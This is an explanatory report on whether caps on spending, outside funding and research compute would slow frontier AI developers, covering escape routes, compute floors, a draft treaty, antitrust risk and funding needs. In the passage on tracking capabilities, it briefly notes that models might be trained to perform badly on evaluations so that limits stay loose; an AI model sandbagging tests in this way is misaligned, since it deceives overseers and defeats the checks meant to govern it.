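# Caps on spending and outside funding in frontier AI development, and whether they bind

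## What spending and funding caps are, and what it means for one to bind

Caps on spending and outside funding are one possible way to slow frontier AI development. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. This training takes a great deal of compute, the work done by specialised chips in large data centres. Some calls for a slower pace come from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing automated AI development, and the AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in response. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also called for slower improvement in AI capabilities (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

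The argument for capping what a developer may spend or raise is that compute limits AI progress and money buys compute, so limiting money should limit progress. Anthropic has told investors that access to compute is becoming the key constraint on AI development, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The question is whether such caps would actually slow frontier AI.

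### Four instruments

A spending cap is an upper limit on what an organisation may spend on a defined set of activities in a defined period. Formula One, for example, limits what each team may spend in a year on the performance of its cars. A funding cap limits outside funding, which includes equity, loans, supplier credit and any other money that does not come from the developer's own operations. A ban on one source also counts, so a law that stopped foreign funds from buying shares in AI companies would be a funding cap.

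An allocation floor is a minimum share of a resource that a rule reserves for one use, which caps the share left for all others. In one example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developers would have to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Most AI proposals measure resources in compute rather than dollars. Because a floor sets shares rather than totals, a developer that increased its total compute tenfold would also have ten times as much for capability research under the same 5%.

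A return cap limits how much an investor may earn. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Such a cap restrains fundraising only indirectly, by making the investment less attractive to investors who hope to earn more.

### What counts as discretionary

Managers call a cost "discretionary" if they can set it afresh in each budget. Textbook examples are advertising, staff training and research. Committed costs are those that an earlier decision, such as signing a lease, has already fixed. Published company accounts don't list discretionary spending separately. Research at a frontier developer is hard to class as discretionary, because much of its cost is compute, which developers order years ahead.

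Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filings for its stock-market listing late that year. Of that, $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, according to partly estimated figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to the end of September 2027.

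Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, described in Mint's *Explained*, has a minimum of $110 billion through April 2036, and Anthropic must pay any shortfall. If a government ordered Anthropic to halve its research compute, Anthropic would still owe Amazon the same minimum, but it could use the freed chips for other work, probably for paying customers. A cap that exempted committed spending would not affect the contract.

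CNA reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of an earlier $518 billion spending plan, or had to pay it regardless of usage. For the $895.4 billion that Anthropic disclosed on 2 November, the only breakdown comes from an investment newsletter, AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), which is a weak source. It lists about $213.8 billion as open to termination or dependent on conditions, which leaves about 76% firm, close to the share in the earlier plan. Even the cancellable part takes time to cancel. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* points out that Anthropic can leave its contract for computing power from SpaceX only from 2027, and with 90 days' notice.

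A cap on discretionary spending would still apply to some of Anthropic's spending. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without a fixed dollar amount, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic also buys some compute at short notice. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so it bought $5 billion of additional short-term compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). At that rate, such purchases would total $20 billion a year, compared with the $70.7 billion due under existing contracts.

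Even there, a cap might restrict work it wasn't meant to restrict. Anthropic bought the extra capacity to meet customer demand, and it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware. If a rule forbade the purchase, Anthropic would decide whether its customers or its researchers got less compute than they needed.

### Three tests and a formula

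A cap binds when it makes the capped party do less of the targeted activity than it otherwise would. This is hard to observe, so people tend to check instead whether the cap is below planned spending or whether reported spending falls. Both can be true while the targeted activity continues almost unchanged.

Someone therefore has to specify the activity first. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would define "pacing" as identifying the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and, past a threshold, encouraging developers to move compute and talent from that research to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. A developer could do all of this without spending less, so total spending would be the wrong thing to measure.

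Once the activity has a name, a simple formula connects the three tests:

real reduction = max(0, planned spending − cap) × (1 − share substituted)

Substitution means moving capped activity to an exempt category, another organisation or another source of money. Suppose a developer plans to spend $14 billion on research in a year under a cap of $10 billion, an excess of $4 billion. If it moves three quarters of the excess elsewhere, $3 billion of research continues outside the cap, and the real cut is $4 billion × (1 − 0.75) = $1 billion. Reported research spending is 29% below plan, but actual research spending is only 7% below it. Under a cap of $15 billion, there would be no excess and the cap would change nothing. It would have $1 billion of slack, which is the gap between the cap and what the developer would have spent anyway.

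In this example, the formula gives a larger real cut from reducing the share of excess spending that escapes the cap than from lowering the cap by $4 billion. Lowering the cap from $10 billion to $6 billion, with three quarters of the excess still escaping, raises the real cut from $1 billion to $2 billion. Keeping the cap at $10 billion and reducing the escaping share to one quarter raises it to $3 billion.

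This formula is crude. The share substituted is unlikely to stay constant, since a tighter cap gives a developer more reason to look for ways around it. A dollar of research at an unfamiliar contractor may also achieve less than a dollar spent in-house, which would make the true reduction somewhat larger than the formula implies. And managers sometimes treat a limit as a budget and spend up to it, so a cap set above what a developer would otherwise spend could raise its spending.

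For a funding cap, the first term becomes planned outside funding, and the developer's own cash and revenue count among the substitutes. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to figures in the Hindustan Times. That would cover nearly two years of contract payments at the $70.7 billion rate, without counting revenue or the $81.3 billion that the November share offering raised, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A ban on new outside funding would therefore have taken a while to bind. Developers have different sources of money, though, so the same ban could bind another company within months.

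### Routes of escape

Capped activity can carry on by six routes.

- Relabelling puts a cost into an exempt category. A developer might book a training experiment as safety work, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great trouble telling the difference, since most research mixes the two. Its remedy is to make developers publish whatever they do with the safety share, so that any gain in capability goes to their competitors as well.
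- Affiliates, partners or contractors outside the cap can do the work. An outside firm could use a developer's model to generate training data and send the data back, which is why the same proposal would bar developers from buying AI-generated data.
- Other funders can replace the money that a cap removes, or the same funder can return in another form. Amazon may own no more than 12% of Anthropic, but it has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, Mint reports.
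- Unrestricted inputs can stand in for the restricted one. Under a limit on compute, a developer can hire more researchers or get more out of each chip.
- Spending before the start date takes the activity out of the capped period. A developer that saw a limit coming could generate training data early, or sign contracts and then ask for their exemption. Contracts can pile up fast: Anthropic's purchase commitments went from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later.
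- Rewriting the cap removes the problem altogether, whether by a higher limit, a new exemption or a postponement.

Replacing one source of money with another often works because money is fungible, meaning that any unit of it will do as well as any other. Economists worry about this in foreign aid. When a donor pays for a school that the government would have built anyway, the government can spend the money it saves on a road. The donation then adds a road to the country, even though all the donor's receipts are for the school.

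A ban on one source of money can fail for the same reason. If a law forbids the use of foreign money for training models, a developer can spend its foreign money on offices and salaries and pay for training with domestic money. A restriction on one source binds only when the unrestricted sources together can't cover the cost of the planned activity.

A separate literature, on soft budget constraints, covers the case where a cap is rewritten. *The Soft Budget Constraint*, by the economist János Kornai (1986), describes firms that can spend more than they earn because another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. The help may come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. By Kornai's definition, the constraint is softer the more probable outside help seems. Firms with soft constraints respond less to prices and use resources less efficiently.

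Kornai was writing about a firm's own budget, but the idea also applies to a legal cap. A cap is soft from the start if a developer expects the legislature to raise it as soon as it begins to bind. The developer will keep hiring and signing contracts, and those contracts then become an argument for raising the cap.

Economists disagree about why budget constraints soften. Kornai blamed paternalism, a solidarity between the authorities and the state enterprises under them. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* finds a stronger cause in central planning itself. Planners allocated goods by balancing what each enterprise produced against what others needed, so they could not let an enterprise fail merely because it made losses. Neither account was about AI, and a market economy has no such plan, but they suggest two reasons a government might loosen a constraint on an AI company. It might favour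 the company as a national champion, or too many other companies might depend on the company's orders. Such dependence is plausible, since Anthropic alone has about $161 billion in largely non-cancellable leases on Broadcom-related equipment.

### Estimating what would have happened without the cap

The planned spending term in the formula is hard to measure once a cap is in force. Nobody can observe what the developer would have spent without the cap, and the developer's own account of its plans is poor evidence if stating a bigger plan might get it a bigger allowance.

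A quasi-experiment estimates what capped organisations would have spent without the cap by comparing them with similar organisations that a law or an accident, rather than a researcher, left uncapped. In a difference-in-differences design, the researcher subtracts the change in spending among the uncapped organisations from the change among the capped ones. Suppose two developers each spend $9 billion on research. The next year, one comes under a cap and spends $10 billion, while the other has no cap and spends $14 billion. The estimate assumes that the capped developer's spending would also have risen by $5 billion without the cap, so the estimated effect is $1 billion − $5 billion, a cut of $4 billion.

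The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the cap. Researchers can make this assumption more believable by checking that the groups moved in parallel in earlier years and by including many organisations in each. The second step is difficult with frontier developers because there are so few.

Substitution can also distort the comparison. If $3 billion of the capped developer's research moves to the uncapped one, as in the earlier example, the uncapped developer's spending rises by $8 billion to $17 billion, and the same subtraction gives a cut of $7 billion. But the two developers' combined spending is only $1 billion lower than it would have been, at $27 billion instead of $28 billion. To find the real reduction, a researcher has to use a comparison group that the displaced money cannot reach or add up the spending of the whole field.

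## Proposals to cap research spending and research compute at AI companies

The most detailed plans for restricting research at frontier developers would limit compute, not money. One would cap the share of a developer's compute that goes into research, and another would cap the total amount. A draft treaty would ban training runs above a fixed size.

### Floors for customers and safety research

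The AI Futures Project's plan, published in August 2026, would require developers to reserve at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The project offers these floors as examples and expects the government to adjust them. If danger seemed close, the project would start by raising the customer floor to 100%. That would amount to a pause in training, since developers would have to leave idle any compute their customers didn't use. Moving to the lower floors would then let training resume.

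Outside auditors, with about the same access to a developer's systems as its employees, would check the customer floor by confirming that work booked as customer service came from customers. Besides the ban on buying AI-generated data, there would be a ban on training models on customers' data or on the logs of serving them. Without this training ban, much of the 70% could help build the next model, because a customer's session with a coding model also records what worked and what failed.

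The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong even if developers used all of it for capabilities. The government would raise the floor towards 25% once it seemed to produce safety research without much gain in capabilities. Developers could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. OpenAI once made a similar voluntary pledge, of 20% of its compute for safety work.

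The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of floors that begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The model leaves 5% of compute for capabilities and assumes that by-products of the safety research help capabilities as much as another 5% would.

The size of the reduction in capability research depends heavily on those by-products. Suppose a developer starts with 60% of its compute in research, which is not far below Anthropic's share in early 2026, including internal use. Not counting by-products, the floors would cut capability research to 5% of compute, a twelvefold reduction. With the assumed by-products, the figure would be 10%, a sixfold reduction. If half of the safety share helped capabilities, it would be 17.5%, only about a threefold reduction.

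Even if the floors were well enforced, most of the delay would come while models were still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project cares more about slowing the later period, when AI systems do much of the research themselves. It therefore also suggests an alternative rule, under which developers would use only models at least nine months old in their own AI research. In its projections, this rule allows faster progress than the floors at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

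Amodei proposed a milder version of the same idea on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successors.

### A cap on research compute, with a tax below it

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), Felipe Calero would limit the amount of research compute instead of its share. Each company would have an annual cap. Below the cap, a tax would start at a threshold high enough to spare small companies and rise ever more steeply as a company approached the limit. A separate cap would restrict the compute in any single training run. Calero isn't sure a slowdown will ever be desirable, and he doesn't specify a level for either cap or a rate for the tax.

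The cap and the tax address different kinds of harm. Calero prefers a firm cap for harms that may arrive suddenly once models pass a certain level, such as a loss of control over a system. For harms that grow gradually, such as those society needs time to adapt to, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and prices out the rest. The tax becomes less effective over time, though, because companies will pay more for research compute as it becomes more productive.

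A tax on research compute would also have to be steep. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on research compute and internal use. If the company had kept its spending the same, a 100% tax would have cost it another $12 billion a year, less than a tenth of the cash and short-term investments it held that September.

The cap on single training runs closes a gap in the cap on total research compute. Under a cap on the total alone, a developer could drop its experiments and put the whole year's allowance into one run. That run could be up to ten times the usual size, because final training runs take up only about 10% of research compute, according to an estimate that Calero draws mainly from one developer in one year. The rest goes to experiments, data generation and other work, which produce most improvements in algorithms, so a cap on single runs alone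 would leave most research untouched.

Calero proposes enforcing the cap through the compute records that companies already keep. Regulators could roughly check these records by subtracting customer use from total compute. A dishonest developer could still record research as customer use, but a large training run would be harder to disguise than a thousand small experiments. Regulators would also have to add up research across related companies, or a developer could split itself in two and claim two allowances. Developers could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress.

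### Training limits in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress at the frontier, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many.

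Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit. Anyone can download many of these, so the coalition could not take them out of use and could only stop people from improving them much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Within 120 days, countries would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities.

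Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10^24 today. To keep capabilities where they were, the coalition would have to cut its limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and monitor clusters of about two chips instead of 16. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

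### Dollar thresholds

None of these plans caps research spending in dollars, and a developed proposal to do so is hard to find. The AI Futures Project's list of possible targets for a pacing rule includes capabilities, several uses of compute, the supply of chips, human researchers and public releases, but not research budgets.

Some proposals use dollar figures as thresholds to decide which companies a law covers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. That compute threshold is ten times the one at which Scher and colleagues would ban a model altogether.

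Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would use spending alone to determine which companies to regulate. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. The o1 models improve when they get more computing time to work on an answer, which a limit on training compute doesn't cover.

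Unlike a cap, a $1 billion trigger gives frontier developers no reason to spend less, because they already spend far more than that. A company spending $950 million might hold back to avoid the rules. Triggers could still make a cap easier to introduce, because lawmakers would have to define AI research spending and companies would have to report it. But the definition would matter much more under a cap. A company that reports $6 billion of research spending as $5 billion would still fall under the $1 billion trigger, but it would be hiding a violation of a $5 billion cap.

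### How quickly each limit loosens

A cap that binds at first may soon stop binding. Suppose that each year algorithms become three times as efficient, chips do 1.5 times as much work per dollar, and a developer's total compute triples. The first figure comes from research, but the other two are assumptions. The table shows how much research each fixed limit would allow after two years compared with its first day, with compute measured by what it can achieve.

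| Fixed limit | What loosens it | Research allowed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per year | Better algorithms | 3² = 9 times as much |
| Dollars per year | Better algorithms, better chips | 3² × 1.5² ≈ 20 times as much |
| Share of the developer's compute | Better algorithms, growth in total compute | 3² × 3² = 81 times as much |

With chip prices unchanged, a fixed research budget would buy nine times as much after two years. Better chips would raise that to about 20 times. A cap on research's share of compute loosens fastest because a developer can raise its allowance by adding total compute. If floors cut research from 60% of compute to 5%, research returns to its old size once total compute grows twelvefold. That takes about two years and three months if compute triples every year, or about 14 months if algorithms also improve threefold a year. With both compute and algorithms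 improving at that rate, a regulator would have to lower the 5% share to about 0.6% after one year to hold research steady.

These figures probably overstate the loosening. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a cap on research compute should slow the gains that erode it. The size of this effect is unclear because a capped developer can still learn from published research and competitors. Calero grants that this might require capping the whole field as well as each company.

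On these numbers, a fixed amount of FLOP is the tightest of the three limits. It is also fairer between companies, because a dollar cap allows twice as much research to a developer that pays half as much for computing. The advantage of a dollar cap is that auditors already know how to check spending. A regulator could use both kinds of cap, as Formula One does by limiting teams' spending and testing.

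The AI Futures Project would counter the loosening by changing the floors as capabilities rise. The government would track capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Developers might train their models to do badly on the tests, though the AI Futures Project expects that auditors could catch this. A limit that needs frequent tightening is also politically difficult, because developers can argue for a looser one each time.

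### What counts as research

Every such limit needs a definition of research, and Ball and Ramakrishnan show how hard this is to write for compute. Discussing triggers, they ask whether compute used to generate training data with one model counts towards the model trained on that data, and whether the repeated part of a training run counts twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Under a cap, each answer would determine how much research a company could do.

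Calero would count failed runs, as well as any computing or paid access to AI models that the company controls and whose results help its research. That settles most of the questions about data generation, but fewer of those about a company's everyday use of its own models. The same model may draft financial reports and fix research code, and someone would have to log which use was which.

Sorting safety research from capability research is harder still, and the rule that developers must publish their safety work is meant to avoid the need for it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that developers won't want to run safety experiments on their newest systems if they have to publish the code, and that experiments on older systems may be less useful. It would therefore exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors to withhold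 more case by case. Because developers could use these exemptions to hide capability research, the auditors would see the full records. This arrangement looks workable at a floor of 5%, but at 25% the auditors would be reviewing a quarter of everything a frontier developer computes.

### Faster progress after release

Critics of pauses worry about an overhang, the potential for rapid progress that builds up while a limit is in force. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so developers can make a large jump when it ends. Calero makes this argument against the six-month pause on training that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 open letter. The pause would delay progress at first, but progress afterwards would be faster than it would have been otherwise. If models become dangerous during this faster period, people would have less time to prepare than if there had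 been no pause.

Compute floors would create an overhang that developers could use very quickly, because a developer could move the chips that serve customers back to research as soon as the rule lapsed. Raising research's share of its compute from 5% to 60% would multiply its research compute by twelve, not counting any chips it had bought in the meantime.

To address this, Calero proposes keeping the limit in place throughout the dangerous stage and raising it gradually. He adds that a limit lasting several years might reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement. Demand is less likely to fall under compute floors, since developers would keep buying chips to serve customers. A gradual release would prevent the sudden jump but would not help with enforcement. As algorithms and chips improve, the forbidden level of capability costs less to reach, and regulators have to watch more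 companies and countries.

The AI Futures Project worries about the overhang mainly for international agreements, which might last for years. For such agreements, it has proposed a form of mutual deterrence in which countries could destroy each other's compute. It is less worried about the overhang from a limit in one country, because it doesn't expect that limit to last long.

### China

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that President Trump objects to a slowdown because "the only one that is happy about it is China". The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. The gap would close slowly because Chinese companies rely on American progress. They adopt American algorithms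 and train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months. Both estimates are rough and come from people who want AI development to slow down. Even if the longer one is right, a purely American cap could last only about a year before the United States had to choose between lifting it and losing its lead. The AI Futures Project accepts this and would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. Racing ahead gains these companies little if China can steal whatever they build.

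A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that this is less hopeless than people often assume. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You should rush if you expect your rival to, but if you expect it to wait, you should probably wait as well, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the risk, and Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax.

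Governments would also need a way to check on each other. Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay that an agreement with China must be either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating would not be a mortal military threat. Limits on chips and training runs are easier to verify than limits on money, because counting the chips in a data centre is simpler than tracing a foreign company's research budget. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* criticised the essay's proposed arrangement as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing its guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

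### Agreements between companies

Developers might agree on a cap among themselves, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn deals between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. They could treat a joint pause in developing and releasing models as such a deal.

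The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that slows down on its own has little to fear because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend than a direct pact, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others. The features that would make a pact work, such as binding commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need. Appealing to safety might not help, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that price competition would endanger the public, and Felstead thinks courts would be slow to accept a similar argument about AI.

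On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Amodei published his September essay and the leaders of the other three publicly backed it, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

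*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that there was an agreement. Public statements of support that set no limit and carry no penalty look like weak evidence of an agreement. A signed, audited cap on research spending would be much stronger evidence. The companies could argue that such a cap limits what they put into their products, not how much they sell, but the plaintiffs' complaint about slower improvement would apply equally to the cap.

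Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety discussions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said companies could begin without one. Felstead thinks a law imposing the cap would mostly remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

Smaller companies have a related complaint. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, who estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. This is a good argument against capping the share of compute that companies can use for research. A developer with ten times the compute would keep ten times the research compute, and a newcomer with few customers could hardly use 70% of its chips to serve them. Giving every company the same cap in FLOP would instead hold back the leaders and let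 others catch up. Calero counts this as a drawback, since having more companies at the frontier makes some risks worse.

### Congress and the data-centre moratoriums

In December 2026, American restraints on frontier AI development were still mostly voluntary. Trump and the heads of leading technology companies had signed an accord in September that relied on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Altman had said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements.

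The leading legislative proposals concern models and how companies test and use them. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block the release of dangerous models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before the House. Amodei's outline of 30 November added evaluators who work inside the company and risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. A rule about what a developer may train would reduce some research but would not limit the company's spending on the rest.

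Voters have acted faster than Congress. In the November elections they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A moratorium on new data centres is a blunt cap on compute. Calero objects that it restricts services for customers as much as research, including specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and poses little danger. A developer can build in the next county or state unless the moratorium covers the whole country. It can also still move chips in existing data centres from serving customers to research.

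## Who pays for frontier AI, and whom a limit on outside money would affect

Frontier developers pay for their research in different ways, so a limit on outside money would affect some of them much sooner than others. In late 2026, investors were covering more than half of OpenAI's spending. Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its costs, while Google and Meta could draw on advertising profits.

### Where the money comes from

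OpenAI hasn't published audited accounts, and most of its figures come from leaked presentations or people who know its finances. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), it was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, spending that much more than its income. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, puts its revenue for the year at $35 billion. OpenAI forecast revenue of $105 billion and cash burn of $40 billion for 2027.

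OpenAI's longer-term forecasts are also unaudited, and they change quickly. A July 2026 presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at $856 billion between 2026 and 2030. In February, OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Its forecast for cash burn in 2026 rose from $8 billion in early 2025 to $17 billion later that year and $25 billion in early 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) shows.

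Investors gave OpenAI $122 billion in March 2026. Most of this seems to have come from Amazon, which committed $50 billion, and from Nvidia and SoftBank, which committed $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to AI developers. In its next round, OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and was still trying to close the round in early December. Dina reports that OpenAI also had no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

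Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter was about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had financed itself partly with notes that convert into shares, and the notes gained value as the company did. The charge used no cash, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

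Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more among companies other than banks. In November, Anthropic's stock-market listing and a private sale of shares raised another $107.3 billion. About $2 billion of that went to co-founders who sold some of their own shares, which left the company with roughly $237 billion.

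Google and Meta can pay for AI from the profits of their other businesses, but they also want outside money. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from selling shares. AI spending may have outgrown even their profits, or they may prefer to issue shares rather than run down their savings.

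Elon Musk's xAI has moved from one group to the other. It raised $20 billion from investors, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain, and then merged with SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX raised about $75 billion when it listed in June, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). A ban on foreign investors would have kept at least Humain's $3 billion out of the xAI round.

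### How much outside money a developer needs

A simple sum shows which developers would feel a funding cap:

outside money needed = planned research and capital spending − cash left from operations

Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as data centres. Cash left from operations is what remains of revenue after the costs of serving customers, selling to them and running the company, but before research. A cap on outside funding binds only if it is below the amount of capital and research spending that this cash doesn't cover. Even then, savings can delay the effect.

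OpenAI's forecasts don't separate research from operations, but that split doesn't affect the gap between total spending and revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026), the July presentation showed revenue of $840 billion over five years, $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, and $262 billion of other spending. Spending would therefore exceed revenue by $278 billion, or about $56 billion a year.

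A cap of $20 billion a year would let OpenAI raise $100 billion over the five years, leaving $178 billion of the plan unfunded. That shortfall is 16% of OpenAI's total expected spending. But OpenAI would probably cut research first, because customers pay for the compute that serves them, and the shortfall is a much larger share of research spending.

Here are three invented developers, with annual figures in billions of dollars.

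| | Burns cash | Near break-even | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned research and capital spending | 50 | 42 | 130 |
| Cash left from operations | 5 | 40 | 150 |
| Outside money needed | 45 | 2 | none |
| Spending under a $20 billion funding cap | 25 | 42 | 130 |
| Spending under a ban on outside money | 5 | 40 | 130 |

The cap halves the first developer's plan and doesn't affect the other two. A complete ban cuts the first plan by 90% and the second by about 5%. The conglomerate has $20 billion to spare, so the ban doesn't affect it.

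The effect on the conglomerate depends on whether the rule treats its AI division as a separate developer and counts transfers from the parent as outside money. Suppose the division only breaks even, and all of the $130 billion goes to it from the parent's advertising business. If the rule does both, the same $20 billion cap on outside funding would in effect cap the division's spending too, reducing it from $130 billion to $20 billion.

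These examples leave out savings. If OpenAI had received all $122 billion of the March money and burned $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, it would have $37 billion left for 2028, not counting earlier savings or the new round. The Financial Times also expected the March money to run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). A ban starting in January 2027 might therefore not bind OpenAI for a year or more. Anthropic's $237 billion would last more than five years even if Anthropic began to burn cash as fast as OpenAI did in 2026.

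Investors grew more cautious in late 2026, which worked a little like a funding cap. OpenAI lowered its fundraising target by at least a third, yet it was on track to burn 80% more cash than forecast. It didn't have to slow down because it still had money it had raised in March. This is a single case over a few months, but it suggests that a cap on new money would be slow to affect a company that has just raised a lot.

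### How revenue growth loosens a funding cap

Revenue growth can stop a cap from binding within two years. Suppose the cash-burning developer starts with revenue of $35 billion, doubles it every year and keeps 60 cents of each additional dollar after operating costs. Its cash from operations rises from $5 billion to $26 billion after one year and $68 billion after two. If its planned spending stays at $50 billion, the outside money it needs falls from $45 billion to $24 billion and then to nothing. The $20 billion cap on outside money cuts its planned spending by $25 billion in the first year and $4 billion in the second, and has no effect in the third.

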